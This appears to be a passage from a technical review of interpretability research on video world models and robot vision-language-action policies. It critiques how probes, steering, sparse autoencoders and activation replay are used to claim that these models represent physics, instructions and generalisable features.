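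Joseph and colleagues rendered 392 clips of a rolling ball, with eight directions, seven speeds and seven starting positions, to test which quantities probes could read. Probes could read the ball's speed from the early layers, but its direction only from about a third of the way through the model. Before that point, each patch of the clip held only part of the information about direction. After it, a probe could read the direction from a single patch, and a probe trained on one half of the frame began to work on the other half.

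Direction and plausibility become readable at the same depth in the encoder, but the probes for the two tasks read almost unrelated parts of the activations, which overlap no more than random directions in activation space would. The shared depth therefore doesn't show that the encoder uses direction to detect impossible events.

The two abilities seem to depend on the same attention heads. In the layers around the sharp rise, some heads mainly link patches that are close together in space and time. The researchers removed these short links and trained probes on the result. As a control, they also tested classification of still photographs from ImageNet.

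| Links removed | Direction ($R^2$) | Plausibility | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.97 | 78.3% | 33.7% |
| Up to 7 patches apart | 0.93 | 62.2% | 33.5% |
| Up to 3 time steps apart | 0.83 | 51.9% | 30.3% |
| Up to 3 patches and 1 time step apart | 0.14 | 61.7% | 33.1% |

This is good evidence that local attention makes the information about movement readable, because photograph classification barely changed in most cases. But the experiment measures only what probes can read afterwards, not what the encoder uses the information for.

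### Steering a probe's own reading

Joseph and colleagues also tried to change the direction of motion by editing the activations. Editing along a single probe direction had little effect, leaving the decoded direction of motion more than 80° from the target. Editing along all the probe directions found at layer 8 reduced the error to below 0.5°. They conclude that the encoder spreads direction of motion over dozens of dimensions. They again measured the result with a probe, because an encoder doesn't generate video that could show the ball turning.

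Measuring an intervention with a probe can almost guarantee the result. In *Causal Physics Steering in Video World Models via Concept Activation Vectors*, Alam (2026) trained plausibility probes on the 12 layers of a small VideoMAE model. The best probe, at layer 5, was right 70.1% of the time. The probe at layer 0 reached 69.8%, so accuracy did not rise sharply as it did in V-JEPA 2. Alam then steered every token's activations $h$ along the layer-5 probe's weights $w$, scaled to length 1.

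With a strength of $\alpha=5$, the probe's estimated probability that a clip was impossible rose to 1.0 for the 72 test clips, and with $\alpha=-5$ it fell to about 0. The first change flipped the probe's classification of 25% of the clips and the second flipped 75%, because the probe had initially classified about three-quarters of the clips as impossible, although only half were.

Alam presents this as control over the model's physical reasoning, but the flips follow from the way the probe calculates its score, $w\cdot h+b$. The push adds $\alpha w/\lVert w\rVert$ to $h$, which changes the score to

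$$w\cdot h' + b = w\cdot h + b + \alpha\lVert w\rVert$$

If $w$ is (3, 4), its length is 5, so a push with $\alpha=2$ raises every clip's score by 10. A large enough push would also change the classification given by a probe trained on random labels.

Alam also applied the push at each layer separately. It flipped 25% of the verdicts at layers 0 to 5 and none at layers 6 to 11, which Alam interprets as showing where the model represents physics. But the probe reads layer 5, so a push at a later layer can't affect its verdict. A more informative test would measure the effect on something computed later, such as the pixels that VideoMAE reconstructs. Alam leaves decoding the steered activations into video to future work.

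### Features that persist from frame to frame

Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) could reveal information about a moving scene that nobody thought to probe for. In *Interpreting Video Representations with Spatio-Temporal Sparse Autoencoders*, Dokme and Vishwanath (2026) trained SAEs on VideoMAE and on DINOv2, an image encoder applied to video frames. Each SAE had 6,144 features and kept only the 64 strongest for each token.

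This cut-off can make features flicker in video. If a feature drops from 64th to 65th place between two frames, it disappears, even if the picture has hardly changed. A feature for a pushing hand might be active in frame 3, missing in frame 4 and back in frame 6. Dokme and Vishwanath measured this flickering by correlating each feature's strength in one frame with its strength in the next. The average correlation was 0.435 for DINOv2's original activations and 0.277 for the SAE's features.

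They therefore added a training loss that rewards the SAE for using similar features at the same position in consecutive frames:

$$L_{\text{time}} = -\log\frac{\exp\big(\text{sim}(f_{t,p},\,f_{t+1,p})/\tau\big)}{\sum_j \exp\big(\text{sim}(f_{t,p},\,f_{t+1,j})/\tau\big)}$$

Here $f_{t,p}$ lists the feature strengths at position $p$ in frame $t$, and sim is cosine similarity. The sum compares position $p$ with other patches, so the SAE can't minimize the loss by using the same features everywhere. The constant $\tau$ controls how sharply the loss distinguishes similar from dissimilar patches.

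This loss raised the correlation to 0.299. A version that also trained one-fifth of the dictionary to reconstruct the activations by itself reached 0.462, higher than that of the original activations. But the SAE then reproduced 28% of the variation in the activations, down from 45% for the ordinary SAE. The loss also assumes that objects stay in place, which is a poor assumption for a rolling ball. Following objects with optical flow might work better, as Dokme and Vishwanath suggest for clips with a moving camera.

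One test of whether the features matter used a probe trained to recognise 174 kinds of action from them. Removing the ten features with the largest probe weights reduced accuracy from 20.2% to 10.9%, while removing ten random features had no such effect. Oddly, removing the top 100 did less damage, leaving accuracy at 16.1%.

The test shows which features the probe depends on, but not whether VideoMAE or DINOv2 depends on them. In another control, the probe was almost as accurate when the SAE had a dictionary of fixed random directions (19.6%) as when it had a learned one (19.7%). High probe accuracy is therefore not evidence that the SAE has found the directions the encoder itself uses.

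### Running a generator backwards

With a generator, researchers can change the activations and look at the resulting clip. But activations for clips with known physics are hard to obtain, because an ordinary run starts from noise and produces an unlabelled clip. In *The Invisible Hand of Physics*, Esmati, Nath and colleagues (2026) obtained them by running the generator backwards from labelled clips.

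To undo a forward step of size $\delta$ exactly, a program would need to know the velocity at the earlier latent $x_t$, the point it is trying to find. Esmati and colleagues use the velocity at the known end of the step instead:

$$x_t \approx x_{t+\delta} - \delta\,v_\theta(x_{t+\delta},\,t+\delta)$$

The error is small if the steps are short. Suppose the latent is a single number and its velocity always equals its current value. A forward step of 0.1 takes it from 1 to 1.1, and the approximate backward step returns it to 0.99. With two steps of 0.05 in each direction, it returns to about 0.995, so halving the step size roughly halves the error.

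The researchers encoded each labelled clip and took 100 backward steps to reach a starting noise from which the model could approximately regenerate it, recording the activations of every block along the way. They did this with Wan2.1 (1.3 billion parameters), CogVideoX and LTX, and trained linear probes on the activations to recognise impossible clips from IntPhys and a similar benchmark, InfLevel.

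Probes on Wan's blocks were right 81.27% of the time on average when the video was halfway between noise and a finished clip, compared with 71.36% for the large version of V-JEPA 2. Accuracy was highest at block 22 of 30, where it reached 88.9%, so the information was easiest to read much later in Wan than where it first appears in V-JEPA 2. On IntPhys 2, a harder benchmark with more realistic scenes, all the generators and encoders scored between roughly 55% and 68%, and the generators had no clear advantage.

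Probes on the encoded clips scored only 50%. Esmati and colleagues conclude that the transformer constructs the information about plausibility, but it is more precise to say that the transformer makes this information easier to read. The encoded clip is the transformer's only source for what happens in the video, so it must already contain the difference between possible and impossible events in some form that a linear probe can't extract.

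### Readings from real clips and faults in generated ones

Esmati and colleagues also intervened on Wan by regenerating 180 plausible scenes while adding random noise to the output of one block at every denoising step. They repeated this for each of the 30 blocks. They then ran each regenerated clip backwards again and used the probe to measure how much more implausible it appeared.

Disturbing blocks 0 to 8 had the largest effect, although plausibility was easiest to read from later blocks. CogVideoX was also most sensitive in its early blocks, and LTX in both its early and late ones. The researchers infer that these models establish physical structure in early blocks, but that it becomes easy to read only in later ones.

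Another explanation is that noise in an early block damages the whole clip, because every later block processes its output. The probe may then classify a distorted clip as implausible even if its objects move correctly. Comparing the scores with a measure of picture quality would help distinguish the two explanations. Esmati and colleagues acknowledge that the probe may bias their measure and that the interventions provide only partial evidence about causes.

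They also write that the models contain this information even when their outputs violate the same physical laws. An example would be the ball that hangs in the air although the network contains the information that it should fall. However, none of their experiments takes a probe reading during a run that generates an impossible clip. The plausibility readings come from benchmark clips, and the evidence of faulty outputs comes from other papers. The experiments show that a generator can distinguish possible from impossible clips when it processes them, but not that it does so while generating an impossible one.

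### Speed, direction, momentum and gravity in three generators

A probe that recognises impossible clips doesn't show which physical quantities a network represents. *Does Physics Live in the Activations?* (Kneifl, Skalski and colleagues, 2026) tested several quantities separately in three larger models that generate video from a starting picture: Wan2.1 (14 billion parameters), CogVideoX-1.5 (5 billion) and Open-Sora 2.0 (11 billion).

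The researchers simulated 200 clips of each of three scenes: a rolling ball, two colliding balls and a ball flying in an arc. Gravity varied from clip to clip but was always weak enough to keep the flying ball in the air for the full 3.4 seconds. They added noise to each encoded clip, rather than running the models backwards, and ran the network on it once with the clip's first frame and an empty prompt. Then they trained linear probes on the activations of the tokens that covered the balls.

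As a control, Kneifl and colleagues trained the same kind of probe on the noisy latent and first frame that the network received. The table gives $R^2$ for the activations, with $R^2$ for this input in brackets, when signal and noise were equally strong.

| Quantity | Wan2.1 | CogVideoX-1.5 | Open-Sora 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed of the rolling ball | 0.98 (0.84) | 0.98 (0.85) | 0.91 (0.78) |
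| Its direction along one axis | 0.99 (0.92) | 0.99 (0.74) | 0.87 (0.88) |
| Total momentum in the collision | 0.74 (0.50) | 0.76 (0.22) | 0.58 (0.59) |
| Gravity | 0.92 (0.27) | 0.90 (0.21) | 0.61 (0.30) |

The speed probes are less impressive than they would look without the control, because most of the information about speed is already easy to read in the input, where one latent frame covers several video frames. The networks' activations improve on the input most for gravity. Open-Sora's activations are no better than its input for momentum or for direction along this axis.

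At the highest noise level, the noise was 10,000 times as strong as the signal. Probes on the input did no better than chance, but probes on Wan and CogVideoX could already recover the rolling ball's speed and direction. The first frame doesn't show which way the ball will roll, so the networks must have combined faint traces of the clip that were spread over the latent. An ordinary run starts from pure noise, which contains no such traces. The probes therefore show how the networks process existing motion, which may differ from how they determine the motion in a new clip.

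These results also complicate one of Esmati and colleagues' conclusions. When they ran Wan backwards in 20 steps instead of 100, it could still regenerate the clips fairly well, but probe accuracy fell from 82% to 57%. They concluded that the information about physics depends on following the model's exact path between noise and clip. Kneifl and colleagues added random noise, which doesn't follow that path, and could still read speed almost perfectly. Either plausibility depends on the path more than speed does, or large backward steps distort the activations in a way that random noise doesn't.

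### Where the information is stored

The tokens covering the ball made up only 1% to 2% of all tokens, but they were usually much more informative than the average over the whole clip. For gravity in Wan, $R^2$ was 0.92 with the ball's tokens and 0.13 with all tokens. Groups of the same size from elsewhere in the picture also did worse than the ball's tokens. Total momentum was an exception, where the score was 0.82 with all tokens and 0.74 with those covering the balls.

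Gravity can't be measured from the ball's position in a single frame, but probes could partly read it from the ball's tokens in one latent frame, with $R^2$ between 0.41 and 0.81. Probes on the same place in the clean latent reached only 0.07 to 0.12. The networks must therefore gather information from several frames and store the result in the ball's tokens. This differs from V-JEPA 2, where information about direction spreads across the picture.

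Information also moves backwards through the clip, because a video model processes all its frames together. In the collision scene, probes could read a ball's later speed from tokens for the time before the collision. For Wan, probes on these tokens scored 80% as high as probes on tokens for the time after the collision.

To test whether the probes depended on the original scene's appearance, the researchers changed the floor, replaced the ball with a can, moved the camera, or increased the number of balls from two to five. They kept each probe's direction but adjusted its scale and offset using ten clips of the new scene.

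| Median $R^2$ | Original scene | Changed scene |
|---|---|---|
| Wan2.1 | 0.98 | 0.88 |
| CogVideoX-1.5 | 0.98 | 0.91 |
| Open-Sora 2.0 | 0.84 | 0.30 |

Probes trained to read speed and direction of movement from Open-Sora predicted almost nothing when the scene had a new floor. The information was still there, because probes trained on the new scene worked well. Open-Sora apparently represents the same movement differently when the floor changes, so the direction in the model's activations that a probe finds for speed in one scene is not a general one.

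### Changing the direction of a rolling ball

The strongest test in these papers changes a generator's activations and measures the movement in the new clip. Kneifl and colleagues used a prompt that allowed a ball to roll left or right, and selected 52 starting noises from which it rolled left. They then regenerated the clips while pushing one block's activations towards the probe's direction for "right", and tracked the ball with a separate object-recognition program. They pushed the activations only during the first 10 of 40 denoising steps, which fits the earlier evidence that movement depends mostly on the early steps.

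For comparison, they either reversed the push or specified the right edge in the prompt without changing the activations. The table shows how often the ball rolled right instead of left.

| Change | Wan2.1 | CogVideoX-1.5 | Open-Sora 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Push towards "right" | 45% | 35% | 31% |
| "Right" in the prompt | 30% | 1.7% | 4% |
| Push in the opposite direction | 0% | 0% | 0% |

This experiment avoids the circularity in Alam's work because the probe that supplied the push wasn't used to judge the result. It also starts from noise, so the model generates a new clip. With 52 clips, Wan's advantage over the prompt could be due to chance, but the differences for the other two models are too large for that.

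The reversed push is a useful control because it has the same strength and never made the ball roll right. But it also disrupted many clips. The ball still rolled left in 77% of Wan's clips, 50% of CogVideoX's and 33% of Open-Sora's. In the rest, the tracking program couldn't assign a clear left or right movement. A random push of the same strength, like the controls used on WaLa, would show how often disruption alone makes a ball change direction.

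### What the successful push leaves unexplained

The probes that read speed, direction and gravity so well used activations averaged over many tokens. The push that changed the video came from a different kind of probe and used a separate set of numbers for every position in every latent frame. When the researchers instead averaged the steering direction over tokens and applied it to every token, weak pushes had no effect and strong ones ruined the clip before the ball changed course.

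A push with this much detail could work without changing any general representation of direction. It might strengthen activations associated with a ball near the centre in the early latent frames, and activations associated with a ball further right in later ones. The ball would then follow that path even if the network doesn't use the direction stored at the ball's tokens to move it. The experiment shows that these activations can control the path, but not that the readable direction normally controls it.

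One test would be to change only the tokens covering the ball, using the same direction vector for each. If the ball turned wherever it was in the picture, the steering couldn't be drawing a fixed path. Kneifl and colleagues suggest restricting steering to the object, but point out that a program would have to track the ball while the model is still generating the video.

Kneifl and colleagues could not steer speed, momentum or gravity. These quantities matter more than direction for explaining physically impossible videos, because a ball can roll left or right without breaking the laws of physics. The results therefore don't explain why a model generates a ball that hangs in the air. They also note that their probes measure physical states and don't test whether the model represents the laws that connect those states.

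To test this directly, researchers could generate many clips of a thrown ball and select those in which it stops falling in midair. They could then read the ball's vertical speed from the activations in each latent frame and compare it with the ball's tracked movement. If the activations contained the speed of a falling ball while the clip showed it hanging, the network would have had the right information without using it. Researchers could then look for the later layers where the ball's motion diverges from that speed. If the activations also showed a speed of zero, the error would have begun earlier, and changing how later layers use the speed wouldn't fix it.

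## What the features found inside robot policies stand for, and whether they control behaviour

If a direction in a robot policy's activations stands for "slow", strengthening it should slow the arm down, and a simulator can record whether it does. Deciding what a feature stands for is harder, because a feature that is active whenever a robot reaches for a bowl could represent the bowl, the bowl's usual position, or a movement learned from a few demonstrations.

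### Finding words in the weights

Häon, Stocking and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for Steering Vision-Language-Action Models*, looked for directions that correspond to words in the model's vocabulary. Their method uses the feed-forward layers, the parts of a transformer that process each token separately. The output of such a layer is a weighted sum of fixed vectors:

$$\text{FFN}(x) = \sum_i f_i(x)\, w_i$$

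For each neuron $i$, the layer adds a fixed value vector $w_i$ scaled by the neuron's activation $f_i(x)$, which depends on the input.

A value vector has the same form as the activations from which the model predicts its next token, so a program can decode it the same way and list the tokens it would make most likely. If the list contains "fast", "quick" and "rapid", a researcher can label the neuron "fast". This needs no robot data, whereas an SAE needs a large collection of activations.

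Häon and colleagues sampled ten value vectors from each layer of π0-FAST and checked whether at least 4 of each vector's top 30 tokens followed a common pattern. They found such patterns about as often as in PaliGemma, the vision-language model on which π0 is based. Training on robot actions therefore left most of the vocabulary's structure in place, although 4 related tokens out of 30 is a lenient standard.

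To steer the model, the researchers chose a group $S$ of neurons with similar lists and set all their activations to a fixed value $\alpha$. This changes the layer's output by

$$\Delta x = \sum_{i \in S} \big(\alpha - f_i(x)\big)\, w_i$$

If a neuron's activation is 0.5 and $\alpha$ is 10, the output moves by 9.5 times its value vector.

### Faster and slower arms

The simulated tests used OpenVLA on LIBERO, a benchmark of tabletop tasks. The researchers tried groups of 10 and 20 neurons and six values of $\alpha$ from 2 to 20. For each setting, the robot attempted ten long tasks, ten times each.

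The gripper moved 27.73% further on average with a "fast" group than with a "slow" one, and 148.54% further in the most extreme setting. Häon and colleagues report that all ten matched comparisons were statistically significant. But the effect sizes, as printed, range from −0.091 to 1.419 standard deviations, so some differences were very small and at least one may have been in the opposite direction. These comparisons also don't show whether the fast group sped the arm up or the slow group slowed it down.

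Changing a group of "up" neurons had more effect in the later layers. The average displacement along the measured axis was 0.007 when the researchers changed only the neurons in early layers, 0.086 for late layers and 0.098 for all layers. The method labels each value vector as if it were already at the output, so the labels are probably most accurate near the end of the network.

Häon and colleagues tested steering on a physical UR5 arm using π0-FAST, which they fine-tuned on 75 demonstrations of moving a toy penguin at different heights and 120 of moving a toy seal at different speeds. The instructions never mentioned height or speed, so the model had to connect "high" or "fast" with the movements without labelled examples. They compared steering with an unmodified run, a prompt containing the added word, and an equally simple intervention on random value vectors. They report that steering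 could control the physical arm as well as the simulated one.

The random vectors serve the same purpose as the random changes in the WaLa experiments. If only the "fast" group makes the arm faster, that is evidence that the label is correct.

### Features that recur across tasks

Besides obvious quantities such as speed and height, a robot policy may represent things that nobody thought to look for. Swann, McGranahan and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Interpretable and Steerable Features in VLA Models*, trained SAEs on OpenVLA and on two versions of π0.5, one fine-tuned on LIBERO and the other on DROID, a large collection of demonstrations from real rooms.

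The researchers averaged activations across all tokens at each moment. Their main SAEs had about 2,000 features, of which 100 could be active at once. In a random sample of 120 features from six layers, people could match 95 to a recognisable event or visual state. But a feature can be easy to interpret without being general. For example, it may be active throughout one demonstration in a particular kitchen and almost nowhere else.

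Swann and colleagues therefore sorted the features by four measures:

- the average number of times a feature switches on in an episode, $\bar o$
- the share of episodes in which it is active, $c$
- its average strength, $\bar a$
- the relative length of its periods of activity, $\bar\ell$

They labelled 15 features as general and 15 as memorized by hand, leaving out ambiguous cases, and fitted a classifier to these 30 examples. For LIBERO, the result was

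$$P(\text{general}) = \sigma(-4.20 + 1.89\,\bar o + 1.80\,c + 0.52\,\bar a - 0.36\,\bar\ell)$$

where $\sigma$ turns the sum into a probability between 0 and 1. A feature that switches on several times in most episodes gets a high score.

| Model and fine-tuning data | General features | Share classified as memorized |
|---|---|---|
| π0.5, LIBERO | 188 of 7,175 | 97.37% |
| π0.5, DROID | 719 of 6,649 | 89.19% |
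| OpenVLA, LIBERO | 42 of 9,389 | 99.55% |

The counts cover four layers of π0.5's vision-language model and five layers of OpenVLA. Swann and colleagues conclude that larger and more varied training datasets produce more general features.

### Why a rare feature need not be a memory

The classifier measures when a feature is active, not where the model learned it. Suppose a feature appears in 99% of episodes, switches on twice in each of them, stays on for a tenth of the episode each time and has an average strength of 0.5. The LIBERO formula gives it a probability of 0.83. If the feature switches on only once per episode, the probability falls to 0.42, and the classifier would call it memorized even though it still appears in 99% of episodes. A feature that marks the end of a task could be classified this way.

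The formula for DROID has different weights:

$$P(\text{general}) = \sigma(-1.78 + 0.74\,\bar o + 2.36\,c + 0.35\,\bar a - 1.04\,\bar\ell)$$

It gives the same once-per-episode feature a probability of 0.80. Part of the difference between the two versions of π0.5 could therefore come from the classifiers. Applying both formulas to both models would show how much.

A feature can also be rare because what it responds to is rare. Swann and colleagues describe a DROID feature that was most active when a robot grasped chess pieces in one office, but also responded more weakly to chess boards elsewhere. They acknowledge that some features that seem general appear in too few episodes to pass their test. They also examined only 2,000 of the about 75,000 DROID episodes the model trained on, so a feature active in only one of the 2,000 may be active in many of the others.

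The figure for OpenVLA is also uncertain. According to the appendix, the researchers used a checkpoint fine-tuned on LIBERO's Spatial tasks but collected activations from LIBERO's Goal tasks, which they describe as matching the model's fine-tuning data. If the checkpoint was in fact fine-tuned on the Spatial tasks, the Goal tasks were unfamiliar to the model, and the result is weak evidence of what it memorized from its own demonstrations.

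The abstract says that most features correspond to memorized sequences from particular demonstrations. The evidence supports the narrower claim that most features were active in few episodes or for long stretches. Researchers could test whether a feature depends on one demonstration by removing that demonstration and retraining the model, as in the experiments on training data.

The same measures may still help compare models. *Beyond Task Success* (2026) uses them and three others to sort SAE features in VLAs and world-action models. It applies the SAEs to current images, imagined future images and actions.

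### Steering and removing single features

Swann and colleagues tested two of the general features by steering π0.5 in LIBERO. They added each feature's direction to every token from the tenth timestep onwards. The first feature, F128, is normally active when the gripper is above an object and about to grasp it. In the three tasks they tried, the steered robot approached the object and hovered above it without picking it up.

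The second feature, F1902, is normally active while the robot carries an object, and more strongly so near the destination. When the researchers strengthened it, the robot skipped the grasp and went straight to the destination, again in three tasks. This result is more informative than the hovering, which might happen simply because the intervention prevents the robot from closing its gripper. A general disturbance is unlikely to send the robot to the basket in one task and the plate in another.

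Both interventions stopped the robot from completing its task, as expected from the labels, so success rates alone would not have shown the main result. Swann and colleagues also found that many features with clear activity patterns had weak or unpredictable effects when used for steering. According to the abstract of a later version, ablating general and semantic features destroys the model's performance.

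Grant, Zhao and Wang (2026) found in *Not All Features Are Created Equal* that the effect of removing a feature depended on the model. They trained more than 520 SAEs on five VLAs and linked features to 79 concepts by comparing tasks that contained a concept with tasks that didn't. They then removed one feature at a time, as Miao and colleagues did with Dora-VAE, and left the rest of the activations unchanged, including the part the SAE can't reconstruct.

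| Model | Combinations of concept and task where removal had no effect |
|---|---|
| SmolVLA | 28% |
| π0.5 | 54% |
| GR00T N1.5 | 59% |
| X-VLA | 82% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 92% |

OpenVLA-OFT is a version of OpenVLA that outputs continuous movements instead of discrete tokens. When removing a feature has no effect, Grant and colleagues take this as a sign that several features share the same information. But in most layers of the action generators in π0.5 and GR00T N1.5, at least 40% of feature removals lowered the success rate by 50 percentage points or more.

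Such large drops show that the feature affects the robot's behaviour, but not that its label is right. If removing a "bowl" feature makes the robot fail at everything, the feature probably contributes to movement in general. Grant and colleagues found that some features did encode general movements without a clear meaning. The "bowl" label would have better support if removing the feature affected only tasks with bowls.

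Researchers can also steer with probes instead of SAE features. In *Observing and Controlling Features in Vision-Language-Action Models*, Buurmeijer, Amo Alonso and colleagues start by asking whether a linear probe can separate features relevant to the robot's actions. Grant and colleagues report that the method then makes the smallest change to the activations that brings the probe's reading to a target, and that on a physical robot this changed both π0.5's grasp and the object it chose. Such a change disturbs the model less than a change of fixed size, because its size depends on how far the reading is from the target.

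### Replaying one task in another scene

Grant and colleagues argue that steering with single features can't show whether a robot follows an object or a remembered location, because the object is usually in that location in the training data. They tried to separate the two possibilities by recording a model's activations during task A and copying them into the same model while it was processing the scene for task B.

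For each timestep, they compared the resulting action $a_t$ with the actions from ordinary runs of the two tasks:

$$\Delta_t = \cos(a_t, a_t^A) - \cos(a_t, a_t^B)$$

A positive value means the robot moved more like it did in task A. The override rate is the share of positive values after excluding near ties ($\Delta_t$ between −0.05 and 0.05). It was 99.6% for π0.5, 99.8% for X-VLA and 96.4% for OpenVLA-OFT, but only 57.0% for GR00T N1.5 and 52.1% for SmolVLA. Near ties made up 60.0% of the steps for X-VLA, so its override rate is based on only the other 40.0%.

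The researchers conclude that π0.5 stores movements tied to fixed coordinates. They reason that a model with a general concept of the task should have used that concept to find the object in the new scene.

The experiment can't establish this for π0.5, because the researchers replaced the activations of all 50 action tokens in layers 16 and 17 of its action expert. The expert has 18 layers, so these are the last two if numbering starts at 0. After them, the model does almost nothing except convert the activations into a movement, and it does this without access to the new scene.

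If the robot in the original run had looked at a cup, measured its position and worked out a path to it, replaying the final activations would still send the arm along the old path. The same would happen if the robot had memorized the cup's location. The high override rate is therefore close to guaranteed, much like the result when Alam steered a probe's own reading. It also makes sense that cutting the fine-tuning data to a tenth made no difference.

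As a control, Grant and colleagues copied in random directions of the same size, and the robot moved more like task A about half the time, as expected by chance. The result shows that the recorded activations contain a specific movement, but not how the model originally chose it.

The researchers also tested π0.5 on a physical UR10e arm. Copying the activations made it perform the recorded task in 26 of 26 runs in one direction and 18 of 26 in the other. When they moved the object by 10 to 15 centimetres, the arm still went to the old location in all 50 runs with copied activations. Without them, it went to the new location, so this version of π0.5 did adjust its path to what the cameras showed in ordinary use.

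The evidence for fixed locations is stronger in tests that don't change the activations. Grant and colleagues cite the LIBERO-PRO benchmark, in which slightly moving the objects reduced the success of OpenVLA and π0 to 0% on all tasks, while π0.5 succeeded at most 38% of the time. These failures show that the models depend heavily on the original layout, but not which part of the network is responsible.

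A more informative replay would change an earlier layer, or only the vision-language model, so that the action expert could still use the new camera images. When Grant and colleagues copied activations into SmolVLA's action expert, the override rate was 78.6% and the arm usually went to the wrong place. When they copied activations into the vision-language model instead, the rate was 25.6% and the robot usually stalled. This fits their view that the vision-language model selects the goal and the action expert produces the movement, though the action expert is also closer to the output, which could also explain its higher override rate.

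### What averaging removes

Both groups had to decide whether to train an SAE on separate tokens or on their average. Grant and colleagues compared the two options by letting the robot act on activations that the SAE had reconstructed. The table shows success rates in simulation.

| Model | SAE trained on separate tokens | SAE trained on averages |
|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 81% | 3% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 80% | 7% |
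| SmolVLA | 67.2% | 66.4% |
| X-VLA | 51% | 80% |
| GR00T N1.5 | 80% | 83% |

For π0.5, the SAE trained on averages still had an $R^2$ above 0.95. An invented example with two action tokens shows how this can happen. The first number in each token describes the scene, and the second tells the gripper to open if it is positive and to close if it is negative:

| | Scene | Gripper |
|---|---|---|
| First action | 10 | 1 |
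| Second action | 10 | −1 |
| Average | 10 | 0 |

An SAE could reconstruct the average perfectly. If the program writes this average back into both tokens, the squared error is $1^2 + 1^2 = 2$, compared with a total squared size of 202. By this measure, the reconstruction preserves about 99% of the activations, but it loses the information the robot needs to open or close its gripper at the right time.

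π0.5 generates 50 actions together, and their tokens have to differ for the robot to approach an object, grasp it and move away. When every token receives the same activations, these stages run together. The reconstruction score barely registers the loss because the differences between tokens are small compared with what they share.

The effect also depends on how the result is written back into the model. The table shows results from replacing the original activations entirely. When Grant and colleagues instead kept the part that the SAE could not reconstruct, averaging no longer ruined OpenVLA-OFT's performance. They don't list π0.5 among the models that recovered.

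The finding is relevant to the SAEs of Swann and colleagues, but doesn't invalidate their steering results. Swann and colleagues averaged the image and instruction tokens in the vision-language model, whereas Grant and colleagues averaged action tokens. When steering, Swann and colleagues added the same direction to every token, which kept the existing differences between tokens. Their SAEs may miss information that depends on a token's position, such as which of two cups is on the left.

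On their project page, Swann and colleagues argue that the timestep is the natural unit for robot data because each one combines an observation with an action. Storage was another reason to use timesteps, since saving every token in a single layer for their 2,000 DROID episodes would have taken about 3.5 terabytes. Their early experiments with separate tokens gave features that were generally harder to interpret, so the easiest features to name may leave out details that the robot needs.

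Making features steadier over time can cause a similar problem. Grant and colleagues tried a training loss that encouraged neighbouring action tokens to use similar features, related to the loss Dokme and Vishwanath used for video. The similarity between neighbouring tokens rose from 0.86 to 0.997, and success fell in every model they tested. Flickering features are harder to read, but some of the changes prompt the robot to move on to the next stage.

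### Features tied to events

Naming a feature by the images that activate it most strongly can hide when that feature matters. *Event-Grounded Sparse Autoencoders for Vision-Language-Action Policies* (2026) instead starts with events in the robot's behaviour. The method picks out key moments in the gripper's movement, groups them within each task by camera image, robot state and time, and then links SAE features to these groups. A vision-language model can add a description.

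In a task with a mug and a drawer, for example, one group might contain the moments when the gripper closes around the mug, and another the moments when it pulls the drawer. A feature that is active in the first group and inactive in the second may represent grasping the mug. If it also controls the grasp, suppressing it should make the grasp fail, but the robot should still open the drawer.

Ranking features by events produced the strongest effects on OpenVLA, and it also worked on π0.5's action chunks. Grant and colleagues report that suppressing the event-related features reduced success in both models. This is better evidence than a picture of a feature's activity, because it shows that the features affected whether the robot finished its task.

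The result for OpenVLA needs a control because the model is very sensitive to SAE reconstruction errors. When Grant and colleagues replaced its activations with SAE reconstructions, success fell to 0% at every layer except the last, even when they suppressed no features. A small error can make OpenVLA select the wrong movement bin, and each wrong token can affect the next. Suppression experiments should therefore either keep the part of the activations that the SAE misses or compare the result with a run that uses the same reconstruction and suppresses nothing.

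Events are also easier to compare across episodes than timesteps are. If one robot grasps a mug after two seconds and another after five, grouping by event lines up the two grasps. But an event still combines several causes, so a feature that is active when the gripper closes could represent contact with the mug, the gripper's width or the command to close. Telling these apart requires different interventions.

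### Whether the instruction reaches the movement

Following an instruction is a good test for these methods because a researcher can change the words without changing the scene. Grant and colleagues ran the robots with an empty prompt on two groups of LIBERO tasks. In the Object tasks, the robot picks up and places different objects, and the scene often shows which one. The Goal tasks all use the same scene, so the robot needs the instruction to select the right task.

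| Model | Object tasks, correct prompt | Object tasks, empty prompt | Goal tasks, correct prompt | Goal tasks, empty prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 91.0% | 31.6% | 92.6% | 5.8% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 100.0% | 96.0% | 98.0% | 12.0% |
| X-VLA | 100.0% | 60.0% | 94.0% | 10.0% |
| GR00T N1.5 | 93.0% | 70.0% | 97.0% | 0.0% |

OpenVLA-OFT hardly needed the instruction for the Object tasks, whereas SmolVLA's success rate on them fell from 89.2% to 0% when the prompt was empty. All four models needed the instruction for the Goal tasks.

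An empty prompt is unusual input, which may itself cause some of the failures. Naming the wrong object is a better test of whether a robot ignores the prompt. X-VLA still completed the original Object tasks 60% to 90% of the time with the wrong object in the prompt, and GR00T N1.5 did so 50% of the time. When instructed not to do a task, π0.5 did it anyway in 29 of 30 runs.

A linear probe on the late layers of each model identified the prompt's category with more than 99% accuracy. Grant and colleagues conclude that the models encode the instruction and that the fault lies later, in the part that produces actions.

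The probe is weaker evidence than the figure suggests. Its categories included correct, empty and negated prompts, and a probe could tell an empty prompt from a full one without any information about the requested object. In π0.5, the goal itself could be read with 76.4% accuracy from the vision-language model and 62.6% from the action expert. Some information about the goal may therefore be missing or hard to read before the robot chooses its movement.

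According to Grant and colleagues, Huang and colleagues (2026) also found that a fine-tuned π0.5 failed on a physical robot when objects moved. Both groups agree that fine-tuning can leave the model too dependent on a familiar layout. Huang and colleagues attribute this to changes in the part of the model that processes images, whereas Grant and colleagues attribute it to the action pathway, which comes later. A probe for the prompt's category can't show which explanation is right, because it doesn't test whether the model has located the object correctly.

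Interventions give better evidence of how the instruction reaches the robot's actions. In one set of 50 runs on the Goal tasks, π0.5 succeeded 6% of the time with an empty prompt. When Grant and colleagues copied in the vision-language model's activations from runs with the correct prompt, success rose to 80%, close to the normal 90%. These activations also contain information from the camera images in those earlier runs, so the gain isn't due to the words alone.

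A more specific edit changed only the positions in the vision-language model that normally hold the instruction. With no words in the prompt, this edit restored the choice of goal in four of the five models, while random edits and edits for the wrong task did not. The edit failed in the fifth, OpenVLA-OFT, which has no separate vision-language pathway. These results are good evidence that the instruction positions can determine the goal in the other four models.

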